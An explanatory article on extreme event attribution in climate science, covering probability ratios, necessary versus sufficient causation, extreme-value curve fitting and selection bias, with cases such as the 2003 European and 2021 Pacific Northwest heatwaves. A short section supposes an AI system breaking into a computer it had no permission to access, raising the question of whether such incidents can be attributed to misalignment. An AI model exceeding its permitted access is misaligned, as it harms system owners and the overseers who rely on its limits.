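# Extreme event attribution: how single disasters are linked to climate change, and whether AI incidents could be linked to misalignment in the same way

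## What it means to say climate change caused a disaster

Extreme event attribution is the branch of climate science that estimates how much human-caused climate change altered the probability or intensity of a particular weather event, such as a heatwave, flood or storm. It dates from the early 2000s, and *Attribution of Extreme Events to Climate Change* (Otto, 2023) counts more than 500 studies. The best-known group, World Weather Attribution (WWA), began work in 2015 and publishes within days or weeks of a disaster, usually stating that climate change made the event so many times more likely or so many degrees hotter. People tend to simplify this to "climate change caused the disaster". Whether that is fair depends on what "caused" means, which researchers in the field did not define for about the first ten years.

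In 1990 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, could not yet attribute even a large part of the observed global warming to greenhouse gases. By 2001 it could report that studies consistently found a human signal in the climate record of the previous 35 to 50 years, according to Tandon (2024) in *Q&A*, a history of the field for the website Carbon Brief. These findings did not show whether climate change had caused a particular flood. Rivers also flooded before industrialization, the weather in any one week depends heavily on chance, and nobody can tell from a rise in the global average temperature whether one river would otherwise have stayed within its banks. Most climate scientists therefore avoided the subject. Wehner (2023), in *Connecting extreme weather events to climate change*, recalls their stock reply that no individual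 event could be tied to climate change, but that whatever had happened was consistent with expectations.

### Allen's question and the summer of 2003

In January 2003 the Thames rose to within about 30 centimetres of the kitchen door of Myles Allen, a climate scientist at Oxford. On the radio, a representative of the Met Office, the British weather service, said that global warming might make such floods more frequent but that it was impossible to attribute this one to past emissions. Allen wondered whether it would always be impossible, or only for now. *Liability for climate change* (Allen, 2003), published in *Nature*, put the question in legal terms: "Will it ever be possible to sue anyone for damaging the climate?" The legal setting matters because a plaintiff sues over a particular loss on a particular date, and evidence of a global trend is little help in such a case.

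Allen replaced the question with one that can be answered. *Operational attribution*, the outline of a later talk by Allen, proposes treating weather events as indivisible, like deaths, and borrowing the methods that epidemiologists use for risk. A doctor cannot identify the part of one patient's lung cancer that came from cigarettes, but can compare how often smokers and non-smokers get the disease and say how much smoking raised this patient's chances.

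The first test case came within months, in the summer of 2003, the hottest on record in central and western Europe. Estimates of excess deaths range from 20,000 (Tandon) to more than 70,000 (Wehner). In *Human Contribution to the European Heatwave of 2003*, Stott, Stone and Allen (2004) wrote that whether greenhouse gases had caused the heatwave in a simple deterministic sense was "an ill-posed question", because almost any such weather might have occurred by chance in an unmodified climate.

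To define a heatwave like that of 2003, the researchers took the mean summer temperature over a large region of continental Europe and set a threshold 1.6°C above the 1961–1990 average. In records going back to 1851, only the summer of 2003 had crossed it. According to Allen's outline, they then compared observed temperatures with the patterns a climate model produces in response to human and natural influences, to estimate how much of the rise in expected summer temperature came from people. Next, they fitted an extreme-value distribution, a type of curve used for rare extremes, to the model's natural year-to-year variation. Finally, they shifted the curve down by the human contribution without changing its shape, and compared how much of it lay above the threshold before and after the shift.

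They judged it very likely (confidence above 90%) that human influence had at least doubled the risk of a summer beyond that threshold. The central estimate was higher but much less certain. The IPCC (2007) discussed the study in its next assessment and included a figure with a best estimate of a four-fold increase. The Encyclopedia of the Environment's *Attribution of singular weather events to climate change* gives a range of two to ten, and Allen's talk gives a best guess of six to ten. The lower bound of a doubling is the most reliable part of the result.

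Popular accounts, including Tandon's, say the heatwave researchers ran a model thousands of times with and without human influence. That better describes a later study, which returned to Allen's original subject. *Anthropogenic Greenhouse Gas Contribution to Flood Risk in England and Wales* (Pall, Aina and colleagues, 2011) examined the floods of autumn 2000. Pall and colleagues explain that the heatwave study used a fairly coarse model and a limited number of simulations, and assumed that warming shifts temperatures without changing how much they vary. This approach is defensible for a whole summer over half a continent, but British floods are smaller and more erratic, and their variability may itself change. So Pall and colleagues simulated the season thousands of times, with and without twentieth-century greenhouse gas emissions, and fed the rain into a model of river flow. In nine out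 of ten cases the emissions had raised the risk of flooding by more than 20%, and in two out of three by more than 90%. The emissions therefore almost certainly raised the risk, and the chance that they doubled it is close to even.

### How the change is measured

Every study of this kind compares two climates. The factual climate is the actual one, including the greenhouse gases that people have added. The counterfactual climate is an estimate of what the climate would be without those gases. Researchers also have to treat the disaster as one of a class of events, all those at least as extreme as the one observed. *Pathways and pitfalls in extreme event attribution* (van Oldenborgh, van der Wiel and colleagues, 2021), a paper by members of WWA, explains that this is because every weather event is unique, and the exact event in all its detail has a probability close to zero in any climate.

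p1 is the chance of such an event in any one year of the factual climate, and p0 is the chance in the counterfactual climate. The return period, the average number of years between events at least that extreme, is 1 divided by the yearly probability. Because it is an average, a town can have a 1-in-100-year flood two years running.

Suppose that a river would flood once in 100 years on average without warming and now floods once in 20, so that p0 is 0.01 and p1 is 0.05. The probability ratio, p1/p0, is 5, meaning that warming made the flood five times as likely. The fraction of attributable risk, 1 − p0/p1, is 0.8. The river now floods five times a century on average instead of once, so four in five floods are attributable to warming.

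The ratio and the fraction give the same information on different scales, but large differences between high ratios become small differences in the fraction. A ratio of 2 corresponds to a fraction of 0.5, a ratio of 4 to 0.75, and a ratio of 10 to 0.9. Otto cites a study of the prolonged heat in Siberia in 2020 that estimated a ratio of at least 600, which corresponds to a fraction above 0.998.

Researchers also report how much warming changed an event's intensity, by comparing equally rare events with and without warming. If the 1-in-20-year flood crests at 6 metres now and would crest at 5.5 metres without warming (both figures invented for the example), then warming added half a metre. The Siberian heat was about a 1-in-130-year event in today's climate, and an equally rare event would have been two degrees cooler without climate change. Allen's advice to treat events like deaths fits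 this measure poorly, because weather events vary in size and deaths don't, so part of a weather event's size can be attributed to warming.

The change in intensity is usually a steadier figure than the probability ratio. Wehner's example is the Texas summer of 2011, about a 1-in-30-year event at the time. The ratio depends on how often the same temperature would occur without climate change, and the best estimate is once in 66 million years. Wehner thinks it would be unwise to publish a claim based on that estimate because it reaches so far beyond any data. He instead reports the lower bound, that climate change raised the chance at least 16-fold. Very large ratios often come from the far end of the fitted curve, where a small change in the curve's shape changes the ratio enormously.

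### Necessary causes and sufficient causes

None of these measures contains a definition of "cause". Hannart, Otto, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and colleagues set out to supply one in *Causal counterfactual theory for the attribution of weather and climate-related events* (2015). Pearl's mathematics of causation was already used in epidemiology and the social sciences. The paper distinguishes two meanings of the word. A necessary cause is one without which the event would not have happened, though other things may also have been needed. A sufficient cause always brings the event about, though the event can also happen in other ways.

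The flood example shows how much these can differ. Suppose the town lives through the same hundred years twice, once without warming and once with it, with the same chance variation in the weather each time.

| Number of years | Without warming | With warming |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | flood | flood |
| 4 | no flood | flood |
| 95 | no flood | no flood |

Suppose a flood has happened in the warmed world. It is one of five, and in four of those five years the river would have stayed within its banks without warming. The probability that warming was necessary for the flood is therefore 4/5, or 0.8. The general formula is 1 − p0/p1, the same as for the fraction of attributable risk. The probability that warming is sufficient is the share of the 99 years without a flood in the cooler world that warming would turn into flood years. There are four such years, so the probability is 4/99, or about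 0.04. The general formula is 1 − (1 − p1)/(1 − p0).

So the same numbers support two causal claims, that climate change very probably caused this flood and that it comes nowhere near guaranteeing a flood.

The formulas depend on two assumptions. The first is that the warming comes from outside the system, which holds in climate simulations because the researchers set the greenhouse gas levels. The second, which Hannart and colleagues call monotonicity, is that warming never prevents a flood that would otherwise have happened, so the table has no row for that case. They consider this realistic for a broad class of weather events. It seems safer for the average heat of a summer than for a single storm, which in a chaotic atmosphere might have gone somewhere else. If the assumption fails, the formulas still give lower bounds. Suppose that warming had prevented the one flood of the cooler century.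 Then none of the five floods in the warmer century would have happened without warming, and the probability of necessity would be 1.

Hannart and colleagues reanalyzed the 2003 heatwave in these terms. Estimates of its return period ranged widely, from 350 to 2,500 years without human influence and from 100 to 1,000 years with it, and the group used 1,250 and 125 years as illustrative values. With those values, the probability of necessity is 0.9 and the probability of sufficiency is 0.0072, so human emissions were very likely a necessary cause of the heatwave and almost certainly not a sufficient one. The group argues that this pattern is normal for rare events, because the rarer an event is, the more other conditions have to coincide to produce it.

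The answer changes if the question is about a heatwave of that size happening at least once in 200 years, rather than in the summer of 2003. With the same yearly odds, the chance is about one in seven without human influence and four in five with it, and the probabilities of necessary and sufficient causation are both around 0.8. Hannart and colleagues point out that this calculation wrongly treats the climate as constant over the two centuries, and that a more realistic version would lower the figure for sufficiency in particular. The answer would still depend on the period, so an insurer with a one-year policy and a government planning for decades can ask about the same size of heatwave and correctly get different answers.

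Courts care about necessity. Hannart and colleagues give the example of a man who fires a gun in an apparently deserted place and hits somebody a kilometre away. The shot was very unlikely to hurt anyone, but the victim would have been unharmed if the man had not fired, and a court would have little trouble convicting him. In civil cases the threshold for the probability of necessity is one half, which a probability ratio of 2 reaches exactly. This is why Stott and colleagues' finding of a doubled risk attracted attention outside climate science. "And once the risk is doubled, then lawyers get interested," Allen told Adam and Hirsch (2008). No lawsuit followed over the 2003 deaths. Allen thought this was partly because most of them were in France, where the law makes such cases difficult.

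Newspapers give their readers neither definition. Hannart and colleagues expect some people in any audience to take "caused" to mean "was necessary for" and others to take it to mean "was sufficient for". Someone who hears "sufficient" will think "climate change caused the flood" means that a warmer climate produces this flood, and will see the next dry winter as a refutation. The same person, told that climate change did not cause the flood but only raised its probability, may well conclude that the flood would have happened anyway. In the example, that conclusion is wrong four times out of five. Scientists had settled on roughly this wording about probability out of caution. The IPCC (2007) wrote that individual extreme events could not be attributed to external influences, though a change in their probability might be. Hannart and colleagues think such wording is often too conservative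 and sometimes false.

They have a similar reply to the objection that every weather event has many causes, so nobody can say emissions caused one. The objection holds only if a cause must be both necessary and sufficient, and hardly anything people ordinarily call a cause is both.

### The loaded die

Allen and others explain this with a loaded die. Suppose a fair die shows a six one time in six and a loaded one shows it one time in three. If someone throws a six with the loaded die, nobody can tell whether the loading caused it. But the loading doubled the chance of a six, so the probability that the loading was necessary for this one is 0.5. The probability that it was sufficient, meaning that it would turn a throw that was not a six into one, is only 0.2. The analogy is useful because it shows that loading can contribute to a single result that was possible without it.

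The comparison with a loaded die is also misleading in some respects. Anyone can check the odds on a die by throwing it many more times, but there is only one Earth, so the extra throws have to come from simulations, which may be wrong. The faces of a die are also fixed before it is thrown, whereas researchers usually define a weather event after it has happened, with some freedom to choose the region, season and threshold. The 1.6°C threshold for the 2003 European heatwave, for example, was chosen because 2003 was the only summer to have exceeded it. Finally, loading a die only changes how often each face comes up. Warming also makes the extremes themselves larger, so a summer like the one in Texas in 2011 is closer to rolling a seven.

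### The same question about AI

People now ask a similar question about AI incidents, events in which an AI system caused harm or took a seriously unauthorised action. Even when the harm is obvious, its cause can be disputed. A model that breaks into a computer it had no permission to access may have been acting on aims its developers never intended, which researchers call misalignment, or it may have misunderstood what it was allowed to do, and the damage can look the same either way. Developers can measure how often a model misbehaves over thousands of tests, much as climatologists can measure a trend. But people notice single incidents and want them explained. A developer with only the test average is in much the same position as the Met Office representative on Allen's radio, who could describe the trend but could not connect it to the flood outside.

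## Evidence from weather records

Some weather stations have measured temperature and rainfall every day for more than a century, and an attribution team normally starts with their data. If heat like last week's used to be rarer, a long enough record should contain signs of it. Philip, Kew and colleagues (2020), in *A protocol for probabilistic extreme event attribution analyses*, describe how WWA looks for those signs. The group arrived at its procedure over about two dozen studies, and it has eight steps:

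1. Decide whether to study the event.
2. Define the event as one measurable quantity, such as the most rain to fall on a river basin in three days.
3. Fit a statistical distribution to past measurements, to estimate how rare the event is now and how rare it was before most of the warming.
4. Check which climate models produce realistic extremes of this type.
5. Calculate the change in probability and intensity in each model that passes.
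6. Combine the results from measurements and models, or conclude that they disagree too much to combine.
7. Find out whether people have become more exposed or more vulnerable to such weather.
8. Publish the result.

Steps 4 to 6 need climate models because weather records can show a trend but not its cause. In India, for example, air pollution and irrigation affect extreme heat as much as global warming does. If fewer than two models pass the checks, Philip and colleagues do not accept the result as a robust attribution statement.

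Step 7 can completely change the explanation of a disaster. When São Paulo ran short of water, researchers found no trend towards low rainfall in the area that supplies the city. Instead, the city's population had grown a lot, and each person was using more water.

For step 8, Philip and colleagues recommend preparing for four possible results, so that a team puts as much effort into publishing a dull finding as a striking one. Climate change may have made the event more likely, as with the extreme rain in Louisiana in 2016. It may have made the event less likely, as with the cold in Peru in the winter of 2013, which was 4 to 50 times as common before most of the warming. It may have made no difference, or the researchers may be unable to tell. Their example of no difference is the Ethiopian drought of 2015, for which the probability ratio could be anywhere from 0.3 to 5. That range excludes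 a very large effect, but the drought could be classified almost as well as "unable to tell".

### Which disasters get a study

Philip and colleagues say teams should choose events by how much harm they did, regardless of the result the team expects. van Oldenborgh and colleagues give WWA's thresholds at the time: at least 100 deaths, a million people affected, or half of a country's population affected. For heat and cold, WWA uses more indirect measures because nobody can count those deaths quickly. It also responds to requests, such as those from national weather services. In either case, the team then has to check whether it has enough historical measurements, suitable models, local partners and time.

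Choosing which events to study by the harm they caused still distorts the overall picture. Melting snow occasionally caused spring floods in England in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, and as late as 1947, but has not recently. A disaster that no longer happens cannot trigger a study, so no attribution study reports that these floods have become much rarer. People also ask whether climate change played a role most often when they already suspect it did. Patrick Brown argues in the Breakthrough Institute's *Do Climate Attribution Studies Tell the Full Story?* that a cascade of selection effects biases the field's collective output.

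WWA's members largely agree. Van Oldenborgh and colleagues write that each study aims at an unbiased estimate for its own event, but that a set of such studies doesn't give an unbiased estimate for extremes in general. So the number of studies that found climate change made an event worse is poor evidence about whether extreme weather is getting worse, and it has no bearing on whether a particular study is right.

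### Turning a disaster into a number

To estimate the probability of an event such as a heatwave, researchers have to define it precisely by choosing a variable, an area, a duration and often a season.

Philip and colleagues prefer to define an event by a variable closely tied to the harm. In India, extreme heat mainly affects people who work outdoors, so afternoon temperature is the obvious variable. In Europe, longer heatwaves do more damage, probably because the most vulnerable people are elderly and indoors, so a three-day average temperature may be better. For a flood, the ideal variable is the water level or river flow at the place that flooded, but researchers often lack a model of the river and use rainfall over its basin instead. For the Brahmaputra in Bangladesh, rainfall and river flow gave comparable results.

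The season can matter as much as the amount of rain. In 2013 rain in central Europe caused worse floods than some heavier storms because it fell in early summer on saturated soil and melting snow, so researchers compared it only with other early-summer rain. Setting an area's boundary also takes local knowledge. For the Ethiopian drought, van Oldenborgh and colleagues describe moving the northern edge from 14°N to 13°N after local experts told them about the influence of the Red Sea.

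A team may instead choose the definition that makes the weather look most unusual, which gives a longer return period. Philip and colleagues allow this but want the team to document which approach it took.

### Fitting a curve to the yearly maximum

The simplest way to look for a change is to split the record in half and count how often the weather passed the threshold in each half. This requires almost no assumptions, but it doesn't work well for rare events. In a century-long record, a once-in-50-years event could easily occur once in one half and twice in the other by chance. Researchers therefore use milder extremes too, often by fitting a curve to the highest value from each year, called the annual maximum.

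The usual curve is the generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution, which statisticians use for the largest value in a large sample. The probability that a year's maximum is no higher than x is

exp{−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)}

where μ is the location, σ the scale and ξ the shape. The location fixes where the curve sits: in about 63% of years the maximum is higher than μ. The scale measures how much the maximum varies from year to year. The shape controls the tail, the part of the curve that covers the rarest events. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes exp{−exp[−(x − μ)/σ]}, and higher and higher values get steadily less likely without ever becoming impossible. A positive ξ makes extreme values more likely than that. If ξ is negative the curve has an upper limit, at μ − σ/ξ, and the probability of anything above it is zero. The hottest day of the year usually has a negative shape. Heavy rain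 usually has a shape that is positive or close to zero.

Next, researchers connect the curve to global warming. They use the global mean surface temperature, smoothed over four years to remove the effect of El Niño, a natural warming of the tropical Pacific that comes and goes. For heat they assume that the curve shifts:

μ = μ₀ + αT

Here T is the smoothed global temperature relative to a baseline, μ₀ is the location when T is zero, and α is how many degrees the local extremes warm for each degree of global warming. The scale σ and shape ξ do not change with T. The researchers estimate μ₀, α, σ and ξ from the whole record, then put in the present value of T to get p1 and the value for about 1900 to get p0. They repeat the fit about 1,000 times on random selections of the same years to see how much the answer varies.

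For rain and wind, researchers assume that the curve scales, meaning that μ and σ grow by the same percentage. This keeps the curve from giving negative rainfall and fits the physics, since the amount of moisture air can hold rises roughly exponentially with temperature. The change in intensity is then a percentage, whereas for heat it is a number of degrees. For the 2016 Louisiana rain, researchers combined records from 19 Gulf Coast stations, each with at least 80 years of data. They estimated that such rain was about a 1-in-500-year event at any one station, that warming had made it 2.8 times as likely (95% interval 1.7 to 3.8), and that it was 17% heavier than equally rare rain in 1900.

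The method assumes that severe extremes behave like the milder ones that supply most of the data, and that the shape of the distribution doesn't change as the world warms. Researchers can test the second assumption with many runs of a climate model, but hardly ever with measurements. They also interpret the link between extremes and global temperature as a response to human activity. *On the attribution of weather events to climate change* (2023) examines this step. Philip and colleagues defend it because natural influences on global temperature over the past century were very small compared with human ones.

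### Why "virtually impossible" depends on the tail

Suppose that a town's annual maximum temperature has a location of 25°C in the cooler climate and 28°C in the present one, with a scale of 2°C in both. These figures, like the rest of the example, are invented. If the shape is zero, the chance of a year with a day above 32°C was

p0 = 1 − exp(−e^(−3.5)) ≈ 0.030

because 32 is 3.5 scales above 25. It is now only 2 scales above the location, so

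p1 = 1 − exp(−e^(−2)) ≈ 0.127

The probability ratio is about 4.3. A day like this came about once in 34 years and now comes about once in 8.

If the shape is −0.2, the curve ends 10°C above its location, at 35°C in the cooler climate and 38°C in the present one. A 36°C day was therefore impossible. The chance is now about (1 − 0.2 × 4)⁵, or 0.00032, which is roughly 1 in 3,100 a year. The ratio is infinite. For the same 36°C day, the shape makes an enormous difference:

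| Shape | Chance per year, cooler climate | Chance per year, present climate | Probability ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 55 | 4.4 |
| −0.1 | 1 in 2,900 | 1 in 170 | 18 |
| −0.2 | none | 1 in 3,100 | infinite |

In every row, the town's hottest days have warmed by the same 3°C. A century of annual maxima is often too little data to tell a shape of −0.1 from one of −0.2, so a researcher might have no good way to choose between a ratio of 18 and an infinite one.

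The ratio is also very sensitive to the threshold when the event is close to the old limit. With a shape of −0.2, the ratio is about 31 for a 32°C day and about 1,000 for a 34°C day. This is why scientists who find an event beyond the old limit tend to write "virtually impossible" rather than "impossible". The phrase means that the event lies at or past the end of a fitted curve, where the curve is least certain.

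Philip and colleagues give somewhat conflicting advice about what to publish in these cases. They first suggest emphasizing the lower bound of the ratio because it is more stable. Later they advise against giving only a lower bound, because most popular accounts drop the words "at least" and readers then mistake the minimum for the best estimate.

### The hottest day in De Bilt

On 27 July 2018, the daily mean temperature at De Bilt, in the Netherlands, reached 29.7°C, far above the previous record. In *Klimaatoverzicht* (2018), a climate column in the Dutch magazine Meteorologica, Geert Jan van Oldenborgh fitted a shifting generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution to the hottest day of each year from 1901 to 2017. He found that the hottest day had warmed by about 3°C since around 1900 (95% range 2 to 4°C), about three times as fast as the world as a whole. World Weather Attribution's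 *Trends in weather extremes* finds that the hottest day of the year has also warmed much faster than the global mean in most regions.

The return period in the climate of 2018 was around 300 years, but the 95% interval included anything above 30 years. The fitted curve had a negative shape parameter, which put the upper limit at about 30 to 32°C in 2018 and 27 to 28°C in 1900. Taken literally, the curve implies that such a day could not have happened in 1900. Philip and colleagues, who use De Bilt as an example, prefer to call it extremely unlikely, because an infinite probability ratio would require all the assumptions behind the curve to be exactly true.

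In the climate model that van Oldenborgh used, De Bilt's hottest days warmed only 1.2 times as fast as the world, which is less than the station recorded, and nearly all other models had the same problem. With that smaller shift, the limit in 1900 would have been roughly 29 to 31°C, and 29.7°C might have been possible. The conclusion that the day was close to impossible depends on the station's trend being accurate and entirely due to global warming.

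### The Pacific Northwest heatwave of 2021

In late June 2021, several cities in the Pacific Northwest of the United States and Canada broke their temperature records by several degrees. The airport at Portland, Oregon, reached 46.7°C, up from a previous record of 41.7°C. Sudden deaths and emergency calls rose sharply, a wildfire forced the residents of the Canadian town of Lytton to flee, and the heatwave later led to lawsuits.

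WWA published a rapid analysis in early July, just over a week after the heatwave peaked. It used the year's highest daily maximum temperature, averaged over an area that includes Portland, Seattle and Vancouver. WWA estimated that the heatwave was roughly a 1-in-1,000-year event in the climate of 2021 and would have been at least 150 times rarer without human-caused warming. It was about 2°C hotter than an equally rare heatwave would have been in the late nineteenth century. WWA concluded that the heatwave would have been virtually impossible without climate change.

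The peer-reviewed version, *Rapid attribution analysis of the extraordinary heat wave on the Pacific coast* (Philip, Kew and colleagues, December 2022), has the same main numbers. It also explains that the temperatures were so far outside previous experience that it is hard to say with confidence how rare they were. The figure of 1 in 1,000 assumes that the heatwave belongs to the same distribution as earlier ones.

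The team's rapid analysis gave two possible explanations for such a jump. One is extremely bad luck, made worse by warming. The other is that the region's climate has started to behave differently, for example because dry soil heats up faster, and that the chance of such heat has risen much more than the gradual trend implies. If the second explanation is right, such heat is more likely than 1 in 1,000, and the 2°C figure probably understates the effect of warming, because researchers estimate the shift behind it largely from ordinary years. A curve fitted to earlier summers cannot show which explanation is right.

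### Starting a study because something extreme happened

Researchers begin a rapid study because an extreme event has just happened, so the record they analyze always ends with an unusual value. Suppose someone throws a fair die until the first six and reports the share of throws that were sixes. If the last throw counts, the reported share averages about 36%, more than twice the true 17%. If it doesn't count, the share is always zero. Both shares are wrong because the decision to stop depended on the result.

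*Timing and spatial selection bias in rapid extreme event attribution* (Miralles and Davison, 2023) shows that fitting extreme value curves right after a disaster gives biased estimates of how common such events are. Including the disaster in the data makes them look too common, and leaving it out makes them look too rare.

WWA has changed its approach to this problem. In 2020, Philip and colleagues left the event out of the fit but required the curve to give it some chance of happening. A year later, van Oldenborgh and colleagues wrote that researchers can include the event as long as its definition doesn't depend on it. For example, somebody who analyzes the temperature of central England every year can include an extreme year. This is a good answer to concerns about the choice of what to measure, but a team can fix its definition in advance and still do the analysis only when something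 terrible has happened.

Miralles and Davison include the decision to stop in the statistics. The analyst first chooses a threshold that would have triggered a study. Every earlier value must have been below the threshold, or the study would have happened sooner, so the analyst divides each one's probability density by the chance of staying below it. The final value must have been above the threshold, so the analyst divides its density by the chance of exceeding it. In their simulations, this gave much less biased estimates of the 200-year level, the value exceeded once in 200 years on average. The ordinary fit with the event included overestimated that level, and the error grew with the size of the event.

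They then tried the ordinary and corrected fits on the Portland record, using a day at least 4°C above the 1981–2010 average annual maximum as the trigger. The ratio in the table compares 2021 with 1951 for any day hotter than 41.7°C, the old record.

| Fit | Probability ratio (95% interval) | Return period of 46.7°C in 2021, in years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, event included | 3.31 (3.20–3.44) | 736 (147–5,744) |
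| Ordinary, event excluded | 1.41 (0.94–2.10) | infinite |
| Corrected, event included | 3.77 (3.68–3.86) | 1,830 (183–16,987) |
| Corrected, event excluded | 1.51 (1.06–2.14) | infinite |

These ratios don't contradict WWA's figure of at least 150, which is for a much rarer event over a larger area and compares 2021 with a colder period. In the table, however, the curve fitted without the heatwave ends below 46.7°C even in the climate of 2021. An analyst using that curve the previous month would have called that temperature impossible at Portland, only weeks before it occurred. This is a good reason to distrust the same sort of curve when it implies that a temperature was impossible in 1900.

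Correcting for the timing raised the ratio slightly, from 3.31 to 3.77. Leaving the heatwave out cut it by more than half, and the ordinary fit was then consistent with no change. So at this one airport, much of the evidence for a large ratio comes from the heatwave itself. Miralles and Davison still consider the ratio more stable than the return period, since any error in the curve tends to push p1 and p0 in the same direction.

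Estimates of return periods are even less reliable. In another of Miralles and Davison's simulations, an event with a true return period of 1,000 years could easily get an estimate between 250 and 4,000 years. They would prefer researchers not to attach a return period to the triggering event at all, and certainly not without its uncertainty. This is a problem for WWA because its researchers usually look in climate models for an event with the same return period as the real one, so an error in the estimate also affects that later step.

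Miralles and Davison acknowledge that the correction has a weakness. Nobody normally records the triggering temperature before a heatwave, so the analyst has to test several guesses. WWA's published thresholds don't help much because they are based on deaths and people affected.

Choosing the place after the event creates a similar bias. Three-day rainfall as heavy as Houston's during Hurricane Harvey in 2017 has a return period of more than 9,000 years at a particular station. Van Oldenborgh and colleagues calculate a return period of only about 800 years for such rain somewhere on the US Gulf Coast. The 800-year figure is a better measure of how surprised people should have been, because WWA would have studied the storm wherever it struck on that coast, although the station figure is more useful to a planner in Houston.

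### Short records

Van Oldenborgh and colleagues want at least 50 years of data, and preferably more than 100. Even with a perfect 100-year record, scientists can estimate the odds of a 1-in-1,000-year event only by assuming that the curve fitted to the record keeps the same form for rarer events.

Many weather records are imperfect. The measured annual maximum at De Bilt jumps by 2°C around 1950, when the way it was measured changed, so van Oldenborgh had to use a corrected series. As a check, he repeated the analysis using only the data from 1951 onwards and got almost the same answer, with a wider margin of error. Older data don't always help. The De Bilt series starts in 1706, but its early values vary too much for researchers to use them to study extremes.

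Gaps in the data can also create false trends. The station at Bikaner, in India, is missing about 30% of its data from the 1970s but almost none from recent years. A station that misses 30% of days will miss about 30% of extremes, so extremes at Bikaner would seem to have become about 1.4 times as common even if nothing had changed. Maps that fill in the spaces between stations can hide missing data. One widely used dataset shows a trend in May temperatures for parts of South Asia where it contains hardly any station data.

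One way to get more evidence is to combine weather stations. Each station adds some independent evidence if storms are small compared with the region and the climate is similar throughout it. Using 13 stations on the Gulf Coast, researchers found that the heaviest three-day rain had become 18% more intense (95% interval 11% to 25%). Even so, estimating the return period of Houston's rainfall required so much extrapolation that they could give only a minimum. Combining stations helps much less with a heatwave like Portland's, which covers a whole region at once, because nearby stations record the same event.

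A short or noisy record can hide a real change as well as create a false one, so Philip and colleagues do not treat the lack of a significant trend as proof that climate change had no effect. World Weather Attribution's *Heatwave in northern Europe, summer 2018* (2018) found that warming had raised the probability of such heat everywhere in the region, but Scandinavian summers vary so much that the measurements there did not yet show the increase. Trends in drought are even harder to detect, because droughts last for months or years and even a long record contains few of them. Van Oldenborgh and colleagues hardly ever find a significant drought trend.

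This defence is reasonable, but it makes the result depend on the models, because measurements without a trend can't confirm the size of the effect.

### Different definitions, different answers

Two analyses of the Dutch summer of 2018 gave very different return periods. WWA's rapid study looked at the hottest three-day period, using forecasts for the last days of July. According to the climate science website Skeptical Science (2018), the study found that such heat would occur once every five to eight years in the Netherlands. Van Oldenborgh, who also worked on that study, got about 300 years for the hottest single day at De Bilt. A newspaper could have cited him to call the same summer either fairly ordinary or nearly unprecedented.

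The area and duration used to define an event also affect the ratio. Averaging over a large region or a whole season smooths out random variation but leaves the warming trend mostly intact, so the ratio goes up. For the European heatwave of 2003, van Oldenborgh and colleagues point out that Stott and colleagues' summer average gives higher ratios than the hottest ten days in a few specific places, which is when the heat did most harm. A team could therefore get a higher ratio by choosing a broader definition.

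WWA mainly guards against this with a rule that the definition should follow the harm as closely as the models allow. The rule removes some of the freedom, and writing the choices down lets other scientists repeat the analysis with different ones. More than one definition can still fit the rule, because the same heatwave can kill elderly people over three days and overload a power grid in an afternoon. Teams also usually make these choices under time pressure. Researchers could report the ratio for two or three reasonable definitions, as they did for a drought in Kenya, where they used several areas and durations. Readers would then know how much the ratio depends on the definition before they repeat any one figure.

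## Evidence from climate models

Weather records alone can't show that warming caused a trend in local extremes, because anything else that rose steadily over the same century would fit WWA's curve about as well. That could be the growth of a city around the weather station, or something unrelated to weather. Attribution teams try to solve this problem with climate models, because in a simulation they control what changes. Not everyone accepts that the models solve it.

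### The charge that attribution is assumed

Roger Pielke Jr., a senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that WWA never investigates what caused a trend. In September 2026, on the day WWA released a study of deadly floods in Nepal, Pielke (2026) wrote that the A in the group's name "should not be attribution, but assumption". He quotes WWA's own methods papers, in which the researchers state that they assume global warming is the main reason the distribution of extremes has changed, apart from natural variation between years. He also objects that smoothing global temperature over four years removes El Niño from the calculation.

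To show where this procedure leads, Pielke applies it to baseball. Major League Baseball had a record 6,776 home runs in 2019. He relates each season's total to global temperature, much as WWA did with the hottest day of the year at De Bilt, and works out what the totals would have been in the climate of 1900. By this calculation, the 2019 record would have been impossible without climate change. He then applies the procedure to the rain from a typhoon that hit Japan in 2019, but replaces global temperature with the number of patent applications filed worldwide. The result is that the growth in patents made the rain four times worse than it would have been in the 1980s.

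Pielke's deliberately absurd examples support his point. Major League Baseball grew from 16 teams to 30 over the twentieth century, which is one obvious reason for more home runs, yet a regression on temperature attributes the whole increase to warming. The usual defence of the fit is that natural influences on global temperature have been small, but that doesn't address whether something other than warming changed the local series.

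Pielke also says that he has replicated 96 WWA studies, all those with enough published data and methods, and that about 30 others can't be replicated. He repeated the figure in the Free Press, a news and opinion site, and Robson quotes that article with approval in *The scandal gets worse*. Neither Pielke's personal newsletter nor the Free Press uses peer review, though Pielke criticizes WWA's rapid reports for lacking it. He left his comparison of WWA's press releases with its technical reports for a later post. The replications could show whether WWA applies its method consistently. They add little to the charge that WWA assumes the cause of each trend, because repeating a regression doesn't show what caused the trend.

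The closest thing to a public answer seems to be an exchange with Andrew Dessler, a climate scientist at Texas A&M University. In *Missing the boat on extreme event attribution*, Dessler (2026) complained that almost no critics engage with the science. Pielke responded in the comments and reprinted the exchange that followed in *Debate*. He pointed Dessler to the WWA replications, but the discussion soon turned to whether climate change can affect a weather event at all. Pielke said it can't, because climate change is an outcome, a change in the statistics of weather, and "no math or methods can rescue" the field from the mistake of treating it as a cause.

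Pielke had made the same point with another baseball comparison in *Is Single Extreme Event Attribution Even Possible?*, arguing that climate change doesn't cause extreme weather, just as a change in a player's batting average doesn't cause home runs. This is a fair point about wording, but "climate change" in an attribution study is shorthand for the greenhouse gases that people have added and the warming that results. If a player's average went up because he got stronger, few people would object to saying that his strength caused some of his home runs.

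### What the simulations add

A climate model is a computer program that divides the atmosphere, and usually the ocean, into a grid and uses physical laws to calculate how heat, air and water move between the cells. Researchers set the outside influences on the simulated climate, called forcings. The main human forcings are greenhouse gases and aerosols, the fine particles in air pollution, and the main natural ones are volcanic eruptions and changes in the sun's brightness. Because researchers choose the forcings, they know everything that could have caused a lasting change in the simulated climate.

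*Formally combining different lines of evidence in extreme-event attribution* (Otto, Barnes and colleagues, 2024) describes the approach that WWA developed over eight years of rapid studies and explains why true attribution requires models.

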